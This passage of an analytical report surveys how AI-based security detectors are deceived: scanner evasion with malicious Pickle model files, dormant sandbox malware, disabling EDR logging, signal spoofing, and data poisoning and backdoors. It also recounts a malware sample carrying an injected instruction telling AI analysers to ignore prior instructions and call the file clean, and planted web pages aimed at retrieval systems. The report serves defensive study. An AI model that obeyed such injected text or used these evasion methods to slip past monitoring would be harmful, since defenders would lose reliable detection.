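The objection with the best experimental support is that detectors can be retrained to recognize camouflaged objects. Zhang and colleagues simulated radar images of military vehicles with small reflectors on them, another way of disrupting an object's appearance. The reflectors cut a detector's mean average precision from 57% to 32%, and retraining on such images restored it to 56%. Retraining could also work against stripes. Newdick suggests that a drone could learn to search for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Humphreys expects retraining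 to take thousands of images, after which the Russians could repaint their vehicles in a new pattern. An expert named Marijan warns in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern might also raise false alarms, flagging a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building.

All of this is reasoning about what the paint should do, and the experts offer no measurements. Newdick wrote that the paint's effectiveness remained to be seen. Brave1 claims to be adapting faster than the Russians, but it is a party to the war and gives no figures. A proper test would show painted and unpainted trucks to the same drone software, on the same roads, in the same light and from the same distances. Comparing how many of each the drones destroy would be less reliable, because the army may have painted the trucks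 that drive the most dangerous routes.

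## How does hiding keep a threat from being examined at all?

Hiding differs from camouflage in that the detector never scores an observation of the threat's harmful part. Suppose a mail scanner gives an archive a low score based on its name and size, without opening it. The malware inside counts as hidden, even though the log contains a score for the archive.

The chance that a system raises an alarm over a threat is a product:

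P(alarm) = P(observed) × P(*s* ≥ τ | observed).

Retraining the model or giving it better features raises the chance of an alarm only for threats the system examines. Suppose a scanner examines 60% of threats and catches 95% of those. It catches 57% overall, and a perfect model would raise this only to 60%. Keeping the old model but examining 90% of threats would raise it to 85.5%.

### Harmful contents in harmless containers

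An attacker can place malware inside a file that the scanner cannot or does not open. For example, the attacker can email an encrypted archive and include the password in the message. The recipient can open the archive but the scanner usually can't, so it can examine only the outside of the file. This kind of hiding tends to be temporary, because monitoring software on the computer may examine the contents once the recipient unpacks them.

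Pictures can carry concealed data too. An uncompressed 12-megapixel photograph stores 36 million colour values, each with 256 possible levels. Changing a value by one level is invisible, so if each value carries one bit, the picture can hold 4.5 megabytes of other data. A scanner that checks only whether the file is a valid picture never examines that data. If a detector does look for concealed data but scores the picture too low, the deception is camouflage rather than hiding. The concealed data does nothing until another program extracts and runs it, and defenders may catch that program instead.

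Indirect prompt injection can also use concealed text, but it counts as false information because it works only if the model reads that text.

### The model files that Hugging Face's scanner missed

The best-documented recent case involves AI model files. Developers share trained models on the website Hugging Face, often in a format called Pickle. A Pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding an object, and the computer carries them out as it loads the file, so an attacker can include instructions that run their own program. Hugging Face checks for this with a tool called Picklescan, which searches for functions listed as dangerous.

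In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs (2025) disclosed that two models on Hugging Face contained malicious code that the site had not flagged as unsafe. The code opened a connection to a fixed internet address, through which someone could control the victim's computer. According to ReversingLabs, the scanner Picklescan probably missed the code because the files used a different compression format from the usual one, which kept it from reading their contents.

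The files were also broken, becoming unreadable soon after the malicious instructions at the beginning. To test whether this mattered, the researchers made a harmless file that wrote a line of text to the disk, and a copy that differed by one byte near the end. Picklescan flagged the intact file. It reported an error and no dangerous functions in the broken copy, but loading that copy still wrote the text. Picklescan checked that a file was valid before searching it, while Python runs each instruction as it reaches it and fails only at the damaged point.

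ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed Picklescan to handle broken files. ReversingLabs sells a competing scanner and had an interest in the finding, but Hugging Face's change suggests that the flaw was real. The damage may have been slight, because the unusual compression also stopped the standard loading function from opening the files. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’* quotes the researcher Karlo Zanki, who thought the models looked more like a proof of concept than an active attack.

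Researchers at another company, Checkmarx, got past Picklescan by using dangerous functions that were missing from its list. Picklescan read those files and did not flag them, so this attack is closer to camouflage than to hiding. Extending the list would fix that problem, but it would not help with files that Picklescan cannot open.

#### How large is the gap?

In *DITTO* (2026), Qin, Li and colleagues examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. They found 9,544 model files that used Pickle, of which 685 had no valid scan result. One of these came from a repository with 2.6 million downloads a month. Users cannot rely on the site's scan for such files, though a missing result doesn't mean that a file is malicious. According to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), Hugging Face was the only major model-sharing site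 with built-in scanners.

Qin and colleagues also tried three scanners on malicious files packaged so that the scanner and the loading software would look for the contents in different places. None of the scanners could scan any of these files. A second set of files concealed the name of the dangerous function by changing a lookup table during loading. Picklescan caught all of these, ModelScan scanned them and passed every one, and Fickling could not scan them. The same trick therefore worked as camouflage against ModelScan and as hiding against Fickling. The researchers' own scanner, which imitates the steps of the loading software, produced a result for all 1,051 files in their benchmark.

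Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, measured how misleading an accuracy figure can be when a scanner skips files. They built 135 labelled families of test files, each made up of one file and any renamed copies. ModelScan reached a verdict on 67 families and was right every time. But it reached no verdict on 48 of the 70 malicious families, so it caught only 22, or 31%. In the formula above, the chance of an alarm after a completed scan was 100%, and the chance of a completed scan was 31%. The files were synthetic, so the percentages do not apply to files in circulation.

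An attacker gains nothing from an unfinished scan if the operator blocks every file without a verdict. But that policy would block harmless files too, since ModelScan also failed to finish on 20 of the 65 harmless families. The operator could switch to ModelAudit, which caught all 70 malicious families in the same test but wrongly flagged 60 of the harmless ones.

### Two meanings of "Trojan"

In ordinary computer security, a Trojan is a program that conceals a harmful part. Machine learning researchers also use the word for a model with a backdoor. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that Defense One mentions, researches how to detect these backdoors.

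A model file can be a Trojan in either sense. In the files that ReversingLabs found, the harmful part was ordinary code that ran when someone loaded the file, regardless of what the model had learned. A backdoor is instead in the learned parameters θ. Safer formats such as Safetensors keep out extra code by restricting a file to data, but they don't remove a backdoor, because it is itself data. Lan and colleagues also warn that scanners of this kind cannot rule out backdoors. Only the program with a concealed harmful part counts as hiding. A backdoored model is a case of algorithmic poisoning, or of data poisoning if the attacker planted the backdoor through training examples.

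### Programs that stay inactive during a test

Many security products run a suspicious program in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what the program does, and a detector then scores the record. A program can hide by doing nothing harmful during the test. It might wait for a certain date, signs of a human user or a particular company's network. The detector then never examines the behaviour that makes the program dangerous, because the record doesn't contain it. A different detector, such as a scanner that reads the program's code without running it, may still find the harmful part.

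Longer tests help, but they are expensive. A company that tests 100,000 files a day for five minutes each needs about 350 sandboxes running around the clock. Extending each test to an hour would require more than 4,000, and a program that waited two hours before acting would still pass.

Attackers can also avoid the isolated environment. MITRE ATT&CK's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026), part of a public catalogue of attackers' methods, describes a group that persuaded victims to turn off such environments and run its code directly on their machines.

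A sandbox can also miss misbehaviour that happens during the test, if it happens in a part of the system the sandbox doesn't record. EURECOM's *Unveiling BYOVD Threats* (2025) explains that most sandboxes monitor only ordinary programs, not the kernel, which is the core of the operating system. Malware can reach the kernel through a driver, a piece of software that normally operates a device. In the research paper of the same name, Monzani, Parata and colleagues (2026) built a sandbox that records kernel activity and ran 8,779 malware samples that loaded 773 different drivers. They found suspicious behaviour in 48 drivers and, after checking by hand, reported seven previously unknown vulnerable drivers. The study shows that recording kernel activity uncovers behaviour that the usual tests miss, though it doesn't measure how often malware lies dormant.

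### Covering an object's visual, thermal and radar signature

A camera or radar can report an object only if the object's signal stands out from the background, and physical cover weakens that signal. A truck in a barn reflects no light into the camera, and insulation can keep a warm engine from showing on a thermal camera. Neither is perfect. If the engine keeps running, its heat will eventually warm the cover or escape through a gap.

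Radar is hard to hide from because its detection range shrinks slowly as an object reflects less. The strength of the echo is proportional to σ/*R*⁴, where σ is the object's radar cross-section (how strongly it reflects) and *R* is its distance. The greatest distance at which the radar can detect the object is therefore proportional to the fourth root of σ. A coating that removes 90% of the reflection shortens that distance by only about 44%. The object is hidden beyond the new limit, but at closer range the radar receives an echo, which the detector may still misjudge.

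The same net can camouflage a truck or hide it. If the net makes the truck look like a bush, it is camouflage, because the camera still records the truck's altered appearance and the detector still scores it. The truck is hidden if it sits in a trench under the net and no part of it shows. A cover may also work against only one kind of sensor. For example, a tarpaulin can hide a truck from an ordinary camera while a thermal camera still detects its heat.

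Chinese companies sell products meant to close several of these gaps at once. According to Defense One, Huaqin Technology markets a material that hides radar, infrared and visual signatures, and Yangzhou Spark offers stealth coatings, radar-absorbing materials and smoke generators. These are sellers' claims without published measurements, so they don't show how much a detector would miss.

### Gaps in the records

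Many detectors work from records that other software keeps, such as logins, running programs and network connections. On individual computers, endpoint detection and response (EDR) software collects these records and can raise alarms or stop an attack. Ransomware has trouble avoiding detection because encrypting many files quickly is conspicuous, so ransomware groups often try to disable the EDR software before encrypting anything.

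Windows protects security software even from administrators, but code in the kernel can shut it down. Attackers often get into the kernel by installing a genuine, validly signed driver that has a security flaw. The Center for Internet Security's *Prominent Qilin Ransomware Leveraging Tool to Disable Endpoint Security Products* (2026) reports that the antivirus company ESET had counted almost 90 tools for disabling EDR by early 2026, 54 of which used vulnerable drivers. At least eight ransomware groups had used one tool, EDRKillShifter.

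The ransomware group Qilin accounted for 24% of the ransomware incidents that US state, local, tribal and territorial governments reported to the center's information-sharing body in 2025, and for 16% in the first quarter of 2026. These figures don't show how often the group disabled monitoring. The center says that Qilin's tool can target more than 300 products, but elsewhere it describes a list of more than 300 driver names. One product can use several drivers, so the number of products may be smaller, and a driver's presence on the list does not prove that the tool works against it.

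US agencies have issued similar warnings. CISA, the FBI and HHS published *#StopRansomware*, an advisory on the Medusa ransomware, in 2025 and last updated it on 18 August 2026. Medusa has affected more than 500 victims, according to HSToday's *CISA Updates Joint Advisory on Medusa Ransomware*. The Center for Internet Security says the agencies' advisory warns of Medusa's attempts to disable EDR with drivers.

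Some attackers leave the monitoring software running but narrow what it covers. MITRE ATT&CK lists about 130 groups, campaigns and malicious programs that have disabled or modified security tools. The malware Raspberry Robin can add a computer's entire main drive to the list of places Microsoft's scanner skips. Salt Typhoon, a group the US government links to China, turned off logging and stopped logs from reaching the systems that collect them. MITRE ATT&CK's *Hide Artifacts* describes attackers who work inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the usual security tools do not monitor.

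Missing records can also look like normal activity. Suppose a detector counts failed logins per hour and the software enters zero when no log arrives. If an intruder stops the log, the detector records zero failed logins and the threat score falls. Marking the value as missing would avoid this error. MITRE ATT&CK lists an unusual absence of expected data as a warning sign, though a laptop that sends no logs may just be switched off.

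Tampering of this kind is similar to algorithmic poisoning, which includes changes to the code that runs a model. Under the observation test, it counts as hiding if the attacker stops the detector from receiving or scoring the activity, and as algorithmic poisoning if the detector still scores the activity but an altered model or program gives the wrong answer.

MITRE divides these methods differently. In April 2026, it split its "Defense Evasion" category into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment" (MITRE ATT&CK, *Updates*, 2026). MITRE D3FEND's *Stealth* defines stealth as concealment that leaves monitoring intact, while impairment interferes with the monitoring. Hiding includes methods from both, since a concealed payload is stealth and a disabled logger is impairment. MITRE's stealth category also includes blending in with normal activity, which this report classes as camouflage.

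### Is hiding an attack on AI at all?

All of this could be seen as ordinary concealment. Smugglers used false-bottomed suitcases long before anyone trained a detector, and disabling a logger would also deprive a human analyst of the same data. The Hugging Face case supports this view, since Picklescan relies on lists of functions and is not a learned model. The machine-learning taxonomies have no entry for hiding because an attacker can hide a threat without knowing anything about θ, and making the model more resistant to crafted inputs would not help.

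Hiding can still work against an AI-based security system. A learned detector depends on the same unpacking software, sensors and logs as a list of rules, so it cannot examine anything they fail to provide. Jacob Simpson makes a similar point about military surveillance in a 2020 article for the Australian defence journal The Forge. He describes a chain of algorithms in which some analyse images, signals and text, another combines the results, and others predict the enemy's actions and recommend a response. An inaccuracy at one stage carries over to every later stage. His article is an opinion piece about systems still in development, and it mainly concerns wrong data, but the same reasoning applies to missing data.

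Training can also make a gap in coverage last longer. Developers often train and test detectors on data from the sensors and logs that the finished system will use. If those sources never recorded a certain kind of attack, neither the training set nor the test set will contain examples of it. The system can then score very well in testing while missing every such attack, and more data from the same sources would not reveal the problem.

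## How does false information make a system see what is not there?

False information may be a fabricated observation, such as the radar echo of a rubber missile launcher, or a fabricated statement, such as a report that a hostile internet address belongs to a harmless company. Either way, the detector can work as its developers intended and still mislead its owner.

Even a better model can't distinguish a decoy from a real launcher if both have the same features *x*, because it computes the same score *f*(*x*; θ) for both, whatever its parameters θ are. To tell them apart, the defender needs another observation, perhaps from a different kind of sensor, or knowledge of where real launchers are likely to be. Most decoys are imperfect copies, though, so a better model often helps somewhat.

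Attackers use fabricated input for three purposes. They can invent a threat to draw a response, such as a missile fired at an empty field, or set off so many alarms that they exhaust the people who have to review them. Both methods rely on false positives. Attackers can also use a false statement to clear a real threat, so that the system produces a false negative and lets the threat through.

### Decoys that draw fire

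The Chinese army used this kind of deception in an exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. According to Defense One, the Blue Force fired on what it thought was the Red Force's artillery and appeared to destroy it in waves. When Blue's units began to move to avoid return fire, the controllers halted the exercise and revealed that Red had already destroyed more than half of them. The Red commander had spread decoy guns across the range, along with "professional stand-ins" that reproduced the signatures of units and troops. These decoys and stand-ins fooled Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting, and Blue gave away its own positions by firing at them.

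Blue therefore lost much more than ammunition, but Defense One's account does not separate the software's mistakes from those of the officers using it. Red and Blue also belonged to the same army, so Red may have known Blue's sensors better than it would know a foreign enemy's.

An October 2026 article on the military-affairs site War on the Rocks proposes judging a decoy's worth by whether the enemy spends more to engage it than the deceiver spent on it, and by whether the deception gives the deceiver freedom of action, for example by opening a route for real forces. The author served at Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine and later founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

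The cost comparison is simple. A decoy that costs *c* and has a probability *q* of drawing a munition worth *m* pays for itself on average if *q* × *m* > *c*. Russia's unarmed Gerbera and Parodiya drones cost less than $10,000 each. They carry a Luneburg lens, a device that strengthens their radar echo until they resemble an armed Shahed drone. Western interceptors cost from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Taking $500,000 as an example, a $10,000 decoy pays for itself if one in 50 draws an interceptor. The article's other prices give very different results:

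| Decoy | What the enemy uses against it | Number needed to match the decoy's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drone, $10,000 | Western interceptor, $500,000 | 0.02 |
| Drone, $10,000 | Ukrainian Sting interceptor drone, $2,500 | 4 |
| Inflatable vehicle, $10,000 | Javelin missile, $216,717 | 0.05 |
| Inflatable vehicle, $10,000 | Attack drone with thermal camera, $2,500 | 4 |
| Inflatable vehicle, $10,000 | Mass-produced attack drone, $400 before explosives and special sensors | 25 |

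Cheap drones have made expensive decoys hard to justify on cost alone, and prices for a high-end inflatable vehicle start at $10,000. "Five Ways to Deceive an AI-Based Security System" proposes disposable radio and heat emitters that cost a fraction of $400, but cites no documented use of them.

Decoys can still be worthwhile by the other measure. Suppose a defender has 20 interceptors, each of which always destroys its target. If 20 armed drones attack, none gets through. If the attacker adds 20 decoys that the defender can't tell apart from the armed drones, ten armed drones get through on average. This proportion of decoys is realistic, since the article cites media reports that decoys made up half of the swarms Russia launched at Ukraine.

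The freedom a deception gains is hard to measure in a real battle. Ukraine's Third Army Corps says deception was a key factor in Operation Vivaldi, in which it retook the settlement of Nove in September 2026. One of its units used fake signatures and invented stories to give the Russians a false picture of the battlefield. But the corps also struck Russian drone crews and, by its own account, disrupted about 20,000 drones, partly by jamming, so nobody can say how much the deception contributed.

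The case for false information is weakest when the target is AI. "Five Ways to Deceive an AI-Based Security System" describes a fake radio call its author made in January 2025, pretending to be in a trench near Pokrovsk. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed Russian soldiers coming out of a bunker there to check, which revealed that they held the position. The call deceived people, but he describes the effect on automated classifiers as "my proposal, not an observed result", because armies do not publish their classifiers' decisions. Russia's decoy drones use up interceptors, but a person may have decided to fire those interceptors. The author also expects any advantage over a classifier to be short-lived, since the enemy can retrain the classifier on decoys already identified.

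### False positions

Many systems use radio signals to locate objects, and an attacker can often imitate these signals more cheaply than the objects themselves. Large ships broadcast their identity, position and course through the Automatic Identification System. Its standard messages contain no proof of who sent them, so someone with a suitable transmitter can report a ship that does not exist, and a real ship can report a false position. If a model raises an alarm when a ship lingers over an undersea cable, an attacker could trigger it by inventing a ship there, or sabotage the cable without triggering it by reporting a position 50 kilometres away.

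Satellite navigation has a similar weakness. A receiver estimates its distance from each satellite by multiplying the signal's travel time by the speed of light. The signals are so weak when they reach the ground that a nearby transmitter can overpower them with imitations. Shifting one imitation signal by a microsecond changes the estimated distance to that satellite by about 300 metres. Software that uses the receiver's position then gets the location of a ship or drone wrong, even though its own calculations are correct.

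Systems that track military forces may also depend on such broadcasts. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) mentions an Iran-linked actor who used Anthropic's Claude models to build a system for tracking US naval forces from public information, including ship and aircraft transponder identifiers. False broadcasts could mislead such a system, though Schuler mentions no attempt to do so.

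### More alarms than anyone can review

An attacker can also overwhelm the people who review a detector's alarms. The invented scanner from the first section raises about 1,095 alarms a day, 95 of them real. If its staff can review 1,500 a day, they can check every alarm. But suppose an attacker sends 10,000 harmless files that day, all similar enough to malware to score above τ. If the staff pick 1,500 of the 11,095 alarms at random, they will review about 13 of the 95 real ones. The detector still flags as many threats as before, but about 82 of the real alarms go unread.

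Flooding a system with false alarms has drawbacks for the attacker. Copying one file 10,000 times is easy, but reviewers can dismiss identical alarms as a group. Reviewers who start with the highest scores may still find the real threats, unless the fakes score just as high. Defenders will also notice from a tenfold jump in alarms that something is wrong. Flooding therefore suits an attacker who needs only a few hours, or who expects the operator to respond by raising the alarm threshold.

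On a battlefield, a flood of decoys can strain software as well as people. The War on the Rocks article suggests, also as a hypothesis, that a decoy may use up an analyst's attention or a classifier's capacity even if they end up rejecting it. The analyst is probably easier to overload, since a person may need several minutes for an image that a classifier can process in a fraction of a second.

### Fabricated images and threat reports

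Generative models have made it much cheaper to fabricate evidence. In *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces*, a report for the Swiss defence procurement office, Meier (2025) explains diffusion models, the usual kind. In training, the model learns to remove random noise from pictures in small steps. It can then start from pure noise and produce a new picture that fits a written description. A forger no longer needs an old photograph, which an opponent might recognise, and can have a program produce pictures in very large numbers.

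Meier distinguishes images that serve as a sensor's output, such as reconnaissance photographs, from those meant to influence people. To deceive a target-recognition system, an attacker has to get a generated satellite image into the pictures the system analyses. This would require breaking into the link if the pictures come from an army's own satellite, but a system that also collects pictures from the internet is easier to reach. The forgery may not fool the system for long, because the next satellite pass can show that the field is empty. Meier expects generated images to affect military deception, but his report is an overview, and he does not test whether they fool recognition software.

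Researchers have tested fabricated text more directly. Security teams exchange threat intelligence, which describes who is attacking whom, how, and from which internet addresses, and some defensive software extracts facts from it automatically. In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, Ranade, Piplai and colleagues (2021) adapted GPT-2, a language model that is very small by current standards, to write false reports. They trained it further on 1,000 security news articles, 16,000 vulnerability records and 500 technical reports on hacking groups. Given the first sentence of a genuine text, it produced a plausible continuation. One continuation falsely placed APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored group, in Moscow.

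Ten security professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, each judged 28 genuine texts and 28 generated ones. They accepted 220 of the 280 generated texts as true, and 206 of the 280 genuine ones. The paper gives their accuracy as 36.8%, but its counts give 47.5%, which is close to chance. They were not allowed to look anything up, whereas at work they could have checked within seconds where APT41 is based. The result therefore shows only that they could not recognise a fake from the text alone.

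Software may not make that check. Ranade and colleagues used a program that builds a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. They gave it a false sentence about the SolarWinds hack, a major breach of a software supplier, and the program recorded clicking an icon as one of the hack's methods. When they asked the database which campaigns had used that method, it returned the SolarWinds hack.

Ranade and colleagues call this data poisoning, since other models may later learn from the database. But the program that read the sentence was unchanged, and it extracted the sentence's claim more or less correctly. Under this report's definitions, false information caused the wrong answer, and the attack would become data poisoning only if someone trained a detector on the database. The experiment went no further than producing the wrong answer. Ranade and colleagues suggest that an attacker could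 insert chosen internet addresses so that a system treated them as harmless and missed a real threat, but they left this for future work.

Security teams have since tried much larger language models for the same task. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) describes tests of models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral on 350 threat reports. The models were inconsistent, and their confidence poorly predicted whether they were right. Neither worked examples nor further training solved the problem. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) attributes such failures to spurious correlations, contradictory knowledge and limited generalisation.

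Both papers study errors on real reports, so they do not show how often a fake one would succeed, and newer models have replaced the ones they tested. They do cast doubt on using a model's low confidence to detect fabricated reports, since its confidence may be unreliable even on genuine ones.

### Text that a language model takes as an instruction

A fake report misleads a language model about the facts. Prompt injection can change the task the model performs. The model receives its operator's instructions and the document it has to analyse as a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. It then computes a probability for each possible next token:

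P(next token | instructions, document, answer so far; θ).

Text in the document can therefore affect the answer just as the operator's instructions do. Developers put markers between the two and train the model to give the operator priority. But the model learns this priority from examples, as a malware detector learns what malware looks like, and an attacker may find wording that the examples did not cover. Well-written database software avoids the problem by accepting commands and data separately, so that it never executes the data, but a language model has no such separation.

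Training a model to disregard every instruction in a document would not work, because a security analyst may want it to follow the steps in a repair manual or explain what a malicious script would make a computer do. The model has to interpret instructions but follow only those its task calls for.

In early June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded a malware sample to VirusTotal that contained a message for AI analysers. According to Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025), the message was an instruction to abandon all previous instructions and declare the file clean. It failed against both models the researchers tried, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, which carried on with their analysis. The malware seemed unfinished, because it printed the data it collected on the screen instead of sending it to anyone. The researchers could only guess why its author had included the message.

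Check Point Research describes one test on each model. Two failures in two independent attempts would be compatible with a true success rate as high as about 78%, so the tests are weak evidence about this message and weaker evidence about better-written ones. They are also more than a year old, and both attackers and models have had time to improve. The sample does show that someone has put the idea into a working program. A successful message could do more than cause a wrong verdict, because some analysts connect language models to tools that can run commands on a computer.

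Such a message could also count as camouflage, since the attacker has added something to a real threat to lower its score. The text that Skylight Cyber added to malware in 2019 worked because Cylance's model associated it with harmless programs. The 2025 message would have worked only if the analyser had accepted a false statement or followed an instruction, so it fits better under false information.

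### Documents planted for a model to find

An attacker can also put text outside the malware, on web pages published for AI systems to find. Many systems answer a question by searching the web or a collection of documents and adding the results to the language model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What You See Is Not What AI Gets*, call publishing such pages "AI grooming" and point out that it requires no access to the model or its training data. The model can read a false page while answering a question, even if it was never trained on that page.

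Shi and colleagues describe how a page can look innocent to a person while giving a program different information. If vis(*w*) is the content of a page *w* that a person can see, and ext(*w*) is the content that a program can extract, the gap between them is

Δ(*w*) = ext(*w*) \ vis(*w*),

meaning everything in ext(*w*) that is not in vis(*w*). It includes invisible text, descriptive data about the page, and values stored in an image's transparency channel. In one of their examples, a cookie banner looks normal, but its transparency channel contains a false claim that all the cookies are necessary.

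Planted pages have more influence when few other pages cover the topic. Shi and colleagues define a data void as a query for which search systems have too little authoritative content. Suppose an attacker plants ten pages, and a model reads the five pages that best match its query. If the query is about a famous hacking group, the attacker's pages must compete with thousands of genuine ones. If it is about an internet address that first appeared yesterday, there may be only two genuine pages, and the attacker's can fill the other three places. Queries about new threats are often data voids, so security analysts may be more exposed than most users.

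Shi and colleagues tested a deployed model that looks for web designs that trick people into giving up personal data, such as misleading consent forms. Manipulated pages materially changed the model's behaviour. A filter the researchers built removed 91% of pages that an AI model had generated whole by a naive method. These results don't measure how often a planted page would make a security model judge an attack harmless. As evidence from outside the laboratory, the researchers cite state-aligned influence operations that used hundreds of affiliated websites. They also cite observations that language models can repeat such coordinated content even when it does not persuade human readers directly.

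### Military systems that mix classified and open sources

Armed forces increasingly use AI decision-support systems. *Beyond Targeting*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes these as software that uses AI tools to ingest, generate, share and act upon information. Using one of them, the Maven Smart System, a US Army corps needed 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. This also means that far fewer people read the original sources and might notice a false one.

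In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) expect enemies to attack the data these systems use. They argue that a system generally becomes more useful as it takes in more data, so its owners have a reason to combine military intelligence with commercial and public sources. Each added source also gives an enemy another place to plant false information. For example, an attacker may easily publish a false shipping document even if they could never alter a classified intercept.

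Mixing sources is especially risky if the system counts copies as independent evidence. Suppose the odds that a ship is carrying weapons parts start at 1 to 100, and a report saying so is five times as likely if the ship is carrying them as if it is not. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, which makes the probability about 56%. If all three repeat a single source, the odds should rise only fivefold, which makes the probability about 5%. An attacker can exploit this error by planting one story and getting others to repeat it.

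This tactic is older than AI. Meier describes how a Soviet operation spread the false story that the US Army had created the AIDS virus. The story first appeared in an Indian newspaper in 1983, two East German biologists supported it with a hoax publication in 1986, and the American broadcaster CBS referred to it in 1987. By then its origin was hard to trace. AI can produce copies of a false story faster, and a system that does not record where each claim came from may treat those copies as confirmation. A separate War on the Rocks commentary on AI agents claims that synthetic content is already flooding the public sources that US military planners use.

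The most serious known failure in such a system seems to have been an accident. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Schuler's summary of CNN's reporting, an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report that looked like any other.

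Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and called off the operation. One of CNN's four sources called the report "entirely false", but CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* adds that it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

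Neither account suggests that anyone planted false information, so the case shows what an error can do, not a successful deception. An enemy could try to cause the same error deliberately, and the two accounts suggest that the report's official format would have helped to hide the error. Bresnick and Probasco warn that corrupted military data could lead to economic losses, civilian harm and escalation, but this is still a forecast.

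## How does data poisoning teach a system the wrong lesson?

A detector's parameters come from its training examples, so an attacker who supplies some of the examples gains some influence over the parameters. Let *D* be the developer's genuine training set and *P* the set of examples the attacker adds. The attacker looks for a *P* that will

minimise *A*(θ′), where θ′ is the θ that minimises the average of *L*(*f*(*x*; θ), *y*) over all examples (*x*, *y*) in *D* and *P* together.

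Here *L* is the usual training error. *A* measures the attacker's failure, and is low when the trained model makes the mistakes the attacker wants. The attacker usually also has to keep *P* small, to save effort and avoid notice. Researchers call this a bilevel, or two-level, problem because one minimisation is inside another. The developer does the inner one by training the model as usual, unaware of *P*, and the attacker does the outer one by choosing *P*. *MetaPoison* (2020) traces the formulation to work from 2008 and 2012.

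The outer problem takes a lot of computation because the attacker must train a model to find θ′ before computing *A*(θ′). In the usual procedure, described in the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), the attacker trains a model on *D* and *P*, adjusts *P* to lower *A*, and repeats, using approximations for large networks. Another survey, *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), reports that attacks on large networks can still require a great deal of computing power and memory. Many attackers skip the search and build *P* by a simple rule, such as adding the same pattern to many files.

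A tiny *P* can be enough. Suppose a training set of 600,000 files contains an unusual string in only four of them, two harmless and two malicious, so the string is no evidence either way. If an attacker adds 96 harmless files that contain it, 98 of the 100 files with the string are harmless, and a model may learn to treat it as a sign of safety. The attacker's files make up only 0.016% of the training set, but 96% of the files with that string. A real model also uses the rest of each file, so an attacker may need more examples.

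### Three aims and two means

Attackers who poison data usually want one of three things. They may want the model to perform badly in general, so that its owner stops using it. They may want an error on one chosen input, such as a particular program. Or they may want a backdoor, so that the model errs on any input that contains their trigger. Each aim corresponds to a different *A*:

| Aim | What the attacker minimises |
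|---|---|
| General degradation | Minus the average of *L*(*f*(*x*; θ′), *y*) over ordinary inputs |
| Error on a chosen input *x*ₜ | *L*(*f*(*x*ₜ; θ′), *y*ₐ), where *y*ₐ is the label the attacker wants |
| Backdoor | The average of *L*(*f*(*x* with the trigger; θ′), *y*ₐ) over many inputs |

An attacker who poisons the data against one chosen input does not have to change that input, as *MetaPoison* points out, whereas a backdoor requires the attacker to add a trigger to the input later. This makes targeted poisoning suitable for harming a competitor, whose program the attacker cannot alter.

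An attacker can poison the training data with falsely labelled examples, such as malware labelled harmless. The attacker can also use clean-label poison, which consists of altered examples whose labels are correct. A harmless program that contains the trigger is still harmless, so a reviewer who checks its label will find nothing wrong.

Poisoning that lowers a model's overall accuracy is much easier to notice than a backdoor. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares the two on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, standard sets of small pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. Flipping labels visibly lowered the models' accuracy. Backdoors succeeded at least 96.67% of the time, yet accuracy on clean MNIST pictures never changed by more than 1.15 percentage points. The largest loss on Fashion-MNIST was 3.3 points, with 20% of the training data poisoned.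 A developer who checks only ordinary accuracy could therefore miss a backdoor.

### Why security systems are exposed

Malware, spam and network traffic keep changing, so developers have to retrain their detectors on recent examples, many of which come from outside sources. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, explain that a security company needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files. Harmless software is especially hard to cover because it is varied. Companies therefore buy files from threat feeds, which accept files from anyone, including attackers. Several antivirus engines then label each file, and there are too many for people to check. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) still names these crowdsourced feeds as a place where attackers can insert poisoned data.

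An intrusion detector that relearns normal activity has the same weakness. In the earlier example, an employee uploads an average of 200 megabytes a day. If the detector relearns that average each month and sets its alarm 150 megabytes above it, an intruder who tops up each day's total to 300 megabytes stays below the alarm at 350. The uploads that camouflage the intruder also become training data, so a month later the learned average is 300, the alarm is at 450, and the intruder can raise the daily total to 400.

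### Poisoned spam filters

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed how little access an attacker might need. They attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads that learns from its users' mail how strongly each word indicates spam. They assumed that an organisation retrained the filter regularly, for example every week, and that the attacker could send mail to its users but could not choose the labels. The filter's owner would correctly label every attack message as spam.

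The researchers filled the attack messages with words that also occur in legitimate mail. A simplified version of the filter's score for a word is

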